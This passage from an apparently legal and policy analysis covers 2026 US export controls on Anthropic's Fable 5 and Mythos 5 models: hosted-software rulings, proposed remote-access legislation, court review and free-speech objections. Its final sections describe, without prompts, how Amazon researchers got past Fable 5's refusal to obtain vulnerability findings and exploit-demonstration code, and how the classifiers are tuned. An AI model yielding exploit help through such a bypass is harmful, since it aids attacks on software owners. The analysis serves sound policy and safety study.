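In January 2009, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. A 2011 BIS opinion addressed whether a cloud provider was making a deemed export if foreign network administrators might see controlled technology that customers had stored on its servers. BIS decided that it was not, because the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data. That reasoning would not help Anthropic with its own weights, which are not its customers' data.

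BIS also took the view that a company does not export software by hosting it on an American server and letting foreign users access it. According to Wiley Rein, this applies only if the users cannot download the software and do not receive any code, license key or controlled technology.

The Toronto engineer can't download Fable and gets no license key, but she does receive code. BIS was presumably thinking of the hosted program's own code, which Fable's answer doesn't contain. Still, unlike older hosted software such as a circuit simulator, which returns the results of a simulation, a language model can write a new program or explain how to build one. The opinions are therefore strong evidence that access alone is not an export, but Commerce could argue that a particular answer contains controlled technology.

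Mayer Brown reported at the end of June 2026 that all three opinions were still on BIS's website and that companies relied on them widely. Cloud providers have built their compliance programs around this position for nearly twenty years, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). However, each opinion responded to particular facts, and BIS could change its position.

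### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress had been trying to change the law for a different reason. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips were renting time on them in data centers outside China. On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. In the debate printed in the *Congressional Record*, the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Another supporter, Bill Huizenga, argued that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."

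The bill would add remote access to the activities that ECRA lets Commerce control. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The use counts only if the Secretary determines that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The law firm Baker McKenzie infers from this condition that the bill might not affect all hosted software.

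Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a narrower version in December 2025. According to Congress Docket, it covers only rented computing infrastructure, and only "foreign persons of concern" connected to listed countries such as China.

| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people connected to listed countries |
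| Services | Any access over a network | Rented computing infrastructure |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States |
| Engineer in Toronto using Fable 5 | Covered, if Commerce finds a serious risk | Not covered |

Some House members may have thought they were voting for something closer to the Senate version. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill applied to people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text printed in the *Congressional Record* refers only to "a foreign person". He also gave the use of tools designed for offensive cyber operations as an example of dangerous remote access. This example is close to what worried Commerce in June, though the debate was mostly about chips.

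Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS needed more authority to control remote access. The bill is some evidence of that, but one chamber's vote in 2026 can't determine what Congress meant in 2018. The bill's supporters also disagreed about current law. Lawler said current law did not apply to remote access. Senator Dave McCormick's office was more cautious, saying in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that ECRA "does not explicitly address" the subject. The think tank IAPS, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, similarly describes the bill as clarifying BIS's authority. Commerce could cite these milder statements to argue that it already had the power and that Congress was only making it explicit.

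The House bill has not become law. On August 7, 2026, it was still in the Senate Banking Committee, according to the *Remote Access Security Act* page on the tracking site PolicySoup.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried once before to control AI models through a public rule, the January 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule limited how many advanced chips different countries could import, but it also created ECCN 4E091, the entry for the weights of large closed models.

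The entry's threshold was 10^26 operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it. BIS excluded open-weight models of any size.

Because 4E091 controlled a model's weights but not access to the model, the Toronto engineer could have kept using a closed model on an American server without a license. But BIS also used the entry to restrict some cloud services. Suppose a Chinese company rented American chips in Singapore and trained a large model on them. The weights would be controlled, and the cloud provider would be giving them to a Chinese customer. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that BIS created a presumption that certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorized export of this kind. BIS could thus discourage the rental without claiming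 that the rental was an export.

Accounts of the rule's end differ because it ended in two steps. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). But 4E091 stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it on November 19, 2026, according to the same firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

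Entry 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, although BIS had never enforced it. The investor newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) lists other provisions that BIS deleted along with the entry, including the definition of "model weights" and a rule that extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

Without a dedicated entry, unpublished weights probably fall into the EAR's residual category for unlisted items. Companies can send items in that category to most countries without a license unless BIS sends them a letter requiring one.

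### The exclusion for published information

The EAR do not apply to published technology or software. Under section 734.7, technology or software is published when it is made available to the public without restrictions on how people pass it on, for example by posting it on a public website. A scientist can therefore put a paper online without first asking whether foreigners will read it.

It also puts most open-weight models beyond BIS's control. Once a developer has posted a model's weights for anyone to download and share, the weights are no longer subject to the EAR, so BIS cannot send an is-informed letter about them under section 744.22. A developer could therefore avoid a control like the June order by posting its model's weights, even though anyone could then run the model without the developer's filters.

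Harvard Law Review also describes section 734.7 as a plausible defense for Anthropic, since it exempts widely disseminated software. That defense seems doubtful for Fable 5, because Anthropic let the public use the model but never gave anyone a copy to pass on.

The exclusion doesn't cover weights until they are published, so BIS could in principle send the developer a letter the day before release, though stopping a publication would raise free speech problems. If a company privately retrains an open-weight model, the new weights are unpublished until it posts them. BIS has written exceptions into section 734.7 for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make a gun. It could propose a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models, but it hasn't.

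### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

BIS returned to remote access in November 2026, issuing a new rule without waiting for the Senate. The rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on American chips. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

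The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to some data centers. The sender needs one if it knows that the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, like those that online shops use to suggest products.

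The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Even at full speed, that many H100s would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers rentals far smaller than a company would need to train a model of the size 4E091 described.

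The BIS rule covers chips that are already abroad. Suppose a data center in Malaysia bought its chips legally and later signs up a large Chinese customer. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs a license even if the data center took no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue.

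In each of these cases, BIS controls a chip that someone ships or puts to a new use. BIS did not declare that renting out computing power is an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

This approach is hard to reconcile with the June letter. If letting foreigners use an item over the internet already counted as exporting it, BIS could have said so in November and applied the same reasoning to chips. It chose a less direct method, which suggests that it did not want a general rule to depend on that theory. This inference is tentative, since BIS may have preferred to regulate the chips, which are easier to track.

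The rule does not affect the Toronto engineer, who works for a Canadian company and uses a server in Virginia. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a data center outside the United States runs a hosted model for a large Chinese customer. The customer sends prompts and receives answers but never rents a chip. However, BIS wrote that it wanted to stop computing power from being used for the "training or running" of advanced models, and the rule covers indirect as well as direct access. On a broad reading, a data center that processes enough of the customer's prompts is providing it with computing power and would need a license. BIS is accepting public comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

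## What the courts could review, and free speech objections

Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law that usually lets people harmed by a federal agency's order sue. Under the APA, a court can set an order aside if the agency misread its statute, skipped a required procedure or acted without a reasoned explanation. Without the exemption, a judge would normally decide whether answering a foreign user's prompt is an export.

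### Section 4821

ECRA's exemption, in section 4821 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, frees BIS's export control work from the APA's main provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. A company therefore can't use the APA to challenge an is-informed letter as arbitrary. One exception is that BIS must offer a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty. Anthropic could have gotten a hearing by defying the letter and waiting for a fine, but it would also have risked criminal prosecution.

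Congress had put a similar exemption in an earlier export control law. ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, reported in 1991 that the earlier exemption made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable".

Courts can still hear some claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Congress must be very clear if it wants to stop courts from hearing constitutional claims, and section 4821 doesn't mention such claims. A company can also claim that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond the powers Congress gave it.

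Ultra vires claims rarely succeed, because the agency's error has to be obvious. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass in football. Commerce did lose one in 1988, in *Dart v. United States*, because a senior official had reversed an administrative judge's decision when the statute let him only affirm, modify or vacate it. In 2022 the same appeals court, in Washington, reviewed a restriction Commerce had placed on exports to Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, over alleged forced labor. The company argued that ECRA did not allow restrictions for human rights reasons, but the court refused to block the restriction because the company had not shown a clear violation of the statute.

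The best ultra vires claim against the June order is that the agencies had not identified the models through the public process that section 4817 requires. That requirement is in ECRA itself, so the exemption from the APA doesn't remove it. But to strike down the order, a court would also have to reject Lutnick's other ground, the military-intelligence regulation, which Commerce could defend with its argument about "diversion". The argument that access to a hosted model is not an export has the same problem. A judge could find Commerce's reading of the law weaker and still uphold the order because that reading was not plainly wrong.

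### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued anyway. The San Jose company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), it asked the federal court in Washington to vacate the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement of the order during the case.

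Legion was a well-chosen plaintiff because some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, whom Lutnick's letter covered. The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, so the government could have blamed most American customers' losses on Anthropic's own decision. Legion stressed in its complaint, as quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access".

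MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) lists three claims:

- **ECRA.** Legion alleged that the order went beyond the export control statute. According to TechRadar, it argued that no existing export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models. This was not enough by itself, because the military-intelligence regulation also applies to items that are not on any control list.
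- **The International Emergency Economic Powers Act.** Presidents used this law to keep export controls running when an earlier statute lapsed. Lutnick's two main grounds lay elsewhere, so this claim mattered mostly as a way to deny the government a fallback.
- **The APA.** Section 4821 was the obvious obstacle here. Legion could have replied that the exemption covers only functions "under" ECRA, and that an order outside ECRA is not one of them. But then the court would have had to decide first whether the order was outside ECRA.

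To get an injunction, Legion also had to show harm that money could not repair later. The complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That is a strong claim about a tool that had been available for little more than three days, as Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* pointed out. Legion argued that AI advances so quickly that a company that falls behind during a suspension can't catch up.

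No court ruled on any of this. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying the case was about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process".

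Legion might have been able to continue its case, because courts sometimes keep hearing a challenge to a withdrawn order if the government could easily issue it again. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had raised the possibility of a repeat when he asked what would stop officials from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI. But Legion would have been paying lawyers to fight an order that no longer affected it.

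### Encryption source code in the 1990s

The three claims MLex lists are about statutes. A free speech claim would have had a better chance of getting past section 4821, and it has some precedent.

In the early 1990s, the US government treated encryption software as a munition and required a license to export it. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. As Rozenshtein recounted in Lawfare in April 2024, the State Department refused permission for the source code and an academic paper describing the algorithm. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that the paper and the code were speech and that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward.

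Commerce took over the encryption controls during the case. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licenses, and that applicants had no firm deadline for a decision and no meaningful review in court.

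That opinion is no longer binding because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The case returned to the district court, which dismissed it in 2003.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Commerce told him he could export a printed book chapter containing encryption code but might need a license to export the same chapter electronically. He lost in district court, which saw code as mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also said courts should consider what the code can do. It sent the case back for the lower court to review under the new export rules, and did not decide whether the old ones were constitutional.

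*Junger* is therefore the stronger precedent, but its help to AI companies is limited because it concerns source code that people can read and leaves the government room to regulate what the code does.

### Weights, answers and access as speech

Rozenshtein argues that model weights are not speech because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what a developer thinks, whereas Bernstein's code let one mathematician explain an idea to another. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

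Another essay in Lawfare argues the opposite. It describes language models as "models of expressive activity" and therefore as a form of pure speech. On this view, restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The essay acknowledges that this is contestable. One weakness is that something made from speech isn't necessarily speech itself. A spam filter also learns from people's messages, but few people would call its settings expressive.

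The argument about weights fits open-weight developers better than Anthropic, which was trying to keep its weights secret and offered the public the model's answers instead.

Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, gives two reasons to protect those answers. The first is that Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source. The second is that AI companies exercise editorial control when they select training data and design guardrails. Barthold argues that these choices are similar to social media companies' choices about which posts to show, which the Supreme Court treated as expressive in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

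The editorial argument is weakest for the answers that worried the government. Anthropic had built classifiers to block those answers, so a user who used a jailbreak to get them was defeating Anthropic's editorial choice. But the order also stopped ordinary answers about history or tax law, for which the argument is stronger.

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that the outputs of modern generative AI are not best understood as anyone's protected speech and belong in categories with weaker protection. He worries that the safety laws most likely to avert a catastrophe would otherwise struggle in court. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT telling a user that Paul was the best Beatle, even if the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree. It is hard to say which human is expressing that opinion. However,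 the article accepts that AI outputs have some First Amendment dimension.

This example is a good objection to treating the answer as OpenAI's speech, but it doesn't answer Barthold's point about the reader. Someone who asks a model to explain a political theory is seeking information, whoever or whatever wrote the explanation. Courts have not resolved whether a language model's output is speech. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to hold that it is, and the case then settled. Lyons thinks many chatbot outputs are protected.

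Users' rights depend on who and where they are. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Legion's developers in Canada would probably have had no speech claim of their own. Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. But the June letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5, and the government could again have said that Anthropic chose to cut them off.

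The best plaintiff for a speech claim might have been a foreign student at an American university who used Fable 5 for research and writing. The First Amendment protects foreigners living in the United States, and the letter covered her directly. She would still have had to persuade a court that using the model was a way of speaking or receiving speech.

Even if she succeeded, the government could argue for intermediate scrutiny, the test the Sixth Circuit applied to source code. Under that test, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and its restriction must not burden much more speech than necessary. Preventing cyberattacks would easily meet the first requirement. The second would be harder to meet, because the order stopped foreign users from asking about anything.

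### What a licensing system would need

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide. This seems sensible, because the system would have a better chance of surviving if courts later decide that weights are speech, and developers would get a fairer process even if they don't.

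The law of prior restraint indicates what those protections would be. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them, the Supreme Court required three safeguards. The censor may hold up a film only for a short, fixed period before a court gets involved, the court must then decide quickly, and the censor, not the cinema, must go to court and prove its case. Other decisions require definite standards for granting or refusing permission, so that officials can't favor certain speakers.

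The Court is less demanding when a permit system doesn't depend on what people say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld a permit rule for large park events without requiring all of the *Freedman* safeguards, but it still expected adequate standards and effective judicial review.

If using a model counts as speech, the June letter would fail even this easier test, because Lutnick published no criteria for granting a license and section 4821 rules out most judicial review. It would fall further short of the *Freedman* standard, because the license requirement had no end date and Anthropic had to apply for permission and justify the request.

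The government's best reply is that it can't wait for a court when someone has a working way around a model's cyber safeguards. But *Freedman* allows a brief hold, so Commerce could block access for a few days and then defend the decision before a judge, in a closed hearing if the evidence was sensitive. Congress would probably have to amend section 4821 to make this a routine part of export control.

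Scholars disagree about how much regulation of AI models the Constitution allows. Mark and Scher classify limits on open-weight releases and on access through a provider's API as administrative prior restraints, but they think courts would probably permit approval-based licensing. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is more pessimistic and sees only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models.

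### The Pentagon ruling and the claim of selective treatment

The First Amendment also forbids officials to punish a company for its opinions, whether or not AI models count as speech. Some critics believe the government did this to Anthropic. EFF's *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* accuses the government of having "repeatedly singled out one AI company" for arbitrary rules and sanctions.

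The strongest evidence comes from a ruling that did not concern the export order. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Her ruling covered actions that President Trump and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth took in February and March, months before Anthropic released Fable 5.

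In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing its views on military AI. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had also backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could access its models through a back door after the military installed them, and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

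Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, violated the statute on supply-chain risks and acted arbitrarily. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the government had acted beyond its legal authority (ultra vires), along with some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

This victory would be hard to repeat against an export order. Lin made her findings about the statute and arbitrariness under the APA, and section 4821 mostly rules out APA challenges to export orders. A company could still argue retaliation and due process.

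Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government had already appealed Lin's preliminary injunction of March 26, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026). Anthropic also challenged a second designation, made under a different statute, in the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25 a divided panel ruled against Anthropic, holding that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The Washington court does not hear appeals from San Francisco, so its decision did not overturn Lin's.

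The government's stated reasons for the June order were the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, the reported bypass and, according to an official, Anthropic's refusal to pause the release. None of these reasons concerned Anthropic's opinions. According to Mayer Brown, the concern about the bypass was access to unrestricted cyber capabilities, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits.

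Critics reply that the process was too loose to rule out other motives. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because officials had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. Londono's (2026) *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns more generally that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

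To win a retaliation claim over the June order, Anthropic would have to show that its criticism of the government was a reason for the order. The government could then try to prove that it would have issued the order anyway. Its case would be stronger than the Pentagon's was, because Lutnick acted three days after the launch, in response to a specific technical report, and withdrew the controls once Anthropic had added a classifier against the reported bypass. The Pentagon had no comparable incident to cite. The technical concern therefore seems more likely to have prompted the order, though hostility toward Anthropic may have made officials quicker to choose such a severe response.

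## The jailbreak evidence behind the order

The technical report behind the June order came from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and was a launch partner in Project Glasswing. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and nobody disputes that the model then identified software vulnerabilities. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was, partly because both sides conflated what this bypass let a user do with what it implied about the rest of Fable 5's safeguards.

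### What Amazon's researchers found

In Anthropic's brief account, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Katie Moussouris, to whom Anthropic privately sent the paper, has given a fuller description. She runs Luta Security, which helps organizations handle reports of security flaws. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and the less capable Opus on open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review. The researchers got past the refusal and then, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts for testing patches.

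Moussouris writes about scripts that test patches, and Anthropic writes about code that demonstrates an exploit. They may mean the same thing, because programmers often test a patch by running the attack it should stop. An attacker could use that script too, but would still have to adapt it to a real target and get access to that target.

According to Moussouris, the researchers already knew where the flaws were. Their experiment could therefore show that Fable 5 would answer a request it should have refused, but not that the bypassed model would find flaws nobody knew about. Mythos Preview had caused alarm in April because it could find such flaws.

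According to Fortune (2026), it is unclear why Amazon tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

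Officials may also have had other evidence. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning before the order. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions a second jailbreak report, from another cybersecurity researcher. But Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, and no official has publicly described a jailbreak worse than Amazon's.

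### The government's case

The most detailed on-the-record statement of the government's case came from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and the administration's former AI czar, who posted it on X the day after the order. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, which enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after he refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Sacks also denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and hoped that Fable 5 could return to general release as soon as possible.

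This case depends on Mythos having unusual cyber ability. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Later testing partly supports that view. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, software that organizes a model's work, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models.

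If Mythos was unusually capable, officials had a reason to treat a hole in Fable 5's filter as more serious than the same hole in a weaker model's filter, because Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Even a complete bypass of a weaker model's safeguards gives access only to that model's skills. But the argument holds only if this particular hole gave access to the stronger model's skills.

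A White House official told Cai and Haslett that Amazon's findings had been checked with the National Security Agency and that officials felt they had "proof". The official did not explain what the findings proved. The agency could have confirmed that Amazon's results were real without determining whether the same method would unlock anything more dangerous.

Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. Amodei joined three calls that Friday with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others. He argued that the bypass was specific and did not carry the risk of a broader jailbreak, but he did not persuade them. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence,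 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic kept both models running until the order arrived, but it is less clear whether the company refused to fix the bypass. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat. Nobody could train and test a new safety classifier in that time, so in practice the government was asking Anthropic to withdraw the models.

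The accounts of the launch also differ. An official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is true, but Anthropic had announced the risk at launch, so the government could have known too. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. A source close to the company had earlier told Axios only that Anthropic gave notice several times and the government did not object.

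Commerce has said little about the technical evidence. It did not immediately respond to questions from Ma (2026) for *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, and Kessler referred questions about risk assessment to CAISI when he testified in July. No CAISI assessment of the bypass has become public. The only account of its view comes from Anthropic, which wrote on June 30 that CAISI researchers had tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

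That summary comes from an interested party and deserves some caution. If it is accurate, Commerce's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the department's order. They may have formed that opinion only after June 12, when they had more time to examine them.

### The reported access by a China-linked group

Citing one unnamed person, Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House imposed the controls partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He could not establish how the White House had learned of the access, which organization was involved or how it had got in. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls, and that Anthropic prohibits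 the use of its products from within China.

The story changed as other outlets repeated it. In Nolan's account, the same report is about a suspicion that the group had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered. Albergotti's article, as updated on June 13, does not connect the group with the jailbreak.

Approved users of Mythos 5 work without the cybersecurity classifiers, so a group that gained access through one of their accounts would not need a jailbreak. The failure would be in how Anthropic or its partners controlled those accounts, and a better filter on Fable 5 would not fix it. If the group instead used Amazon's method on Fable 5, then an adversary found the same weakness within days of the launch.

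Lutnick's letter doesn't help decide between these versions, because he cited a risk that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, which could exist even if no one had obtained them yet. The suspicion may be correct, but it has a single source, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, and one source is too little to count it as evidence for the order.

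### Anthropic's comparison with other models

On the night of the order, Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them without a bypass.

Anthropic published a fuller comparison on June 30, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for more than two weeks. It reported that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the exploit demonstration. It named eight: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models.

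If a small model like Haiku 4.5 can write the same demonstration, it is hard to call it a cyber weapon. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and did not publish how many attempts each model needed, how many false alarms each raised, or whether it told the models where to look, which would have made a flaw easier to confirm. Anthropic also did not say whether any of the eight models needed a bypass to write the exploit code. Its June 12 statement had not mentioned exploit code, which made the finding sound milder than it was.

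Some outside evidence supports the comparison. Moussouris's account indicates that the researchers got their results from Opus as well as from Fable 5. The security experts who signed the open letter to Lutnick wrote that people could reproduce the reported issues in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi, according to CyberScoop. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but not uniquely good. However, Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not yet read the paper, so their letter is better evidence of what security professionals can do with other models than of what Amazon found.

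Anthropic also pointed to the testing of Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic's own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic reported on June 30 that nobody had found one since.

### Moussouris's reading of the paper

Moussouris disputed that there had been a jailbreak. In a post that Ma quotes, she called the researchers' method "Defense Oriented Prompting" and said it drew on capabilities defenders need. Defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes, and she considers help with that work the most valuable thing an AI model can do for security.

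Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she is well qualified and also has ties to the government. She serves on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department and spent years helping to renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. In 2013 its members had added a control on "intrusion software" so broad that it accidentally covered people who report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. She and her colleagues eventually won exemptions for that work.

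Her claim that this was not a jailbreak goes too far. Fable 5 refused a request, and the researchers then got it to do much the same thing. That is a bypass whatever their purpose, and Anthropic puts it in its mildest class of jailbreak. A criminal could also claim to be a defender, and the model would have no good way to tell.

Moussouris is more persuasive in her prediction that any attempt to block this behavior would make the model worse at defensive work. Anthropic admitted that its replacement classifier flags more harmless coding requests. In July she was still arguing that "trigger-happy guardrails" hold defenders back, because the bugs remain in the software whether or not a model is allowed to find them.

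### Safety margins and classes of jailbreak

In early July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, sorted into four categories:

- **Prohibited use** helps attackers far more than defenders. Examples are writing ransomware and sabotaging a power grid. Anthropic aims to block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use** is work that professionals do with permission and criminals do without it, such as breaking into a network or developing an exploit. Anthropic blocks this as well, until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
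- **Low-risk dual use** includes finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction of them as a precaution.
- **Benign use** includes debugging and repairing flaws that someone has already identified. Anthropic does not intend to block it.

The safety margin allows for a classifier's mistakes in sorting requests. Suppose the classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, and harmful requests nearly always score above 60. If Anthropic blocked only requests above 60, an attacker whose request scored 55 would get an answer, so it blocks everything above 30. Most requests between 30 and 60 are harmless, and the people who make them get a needless refusal.

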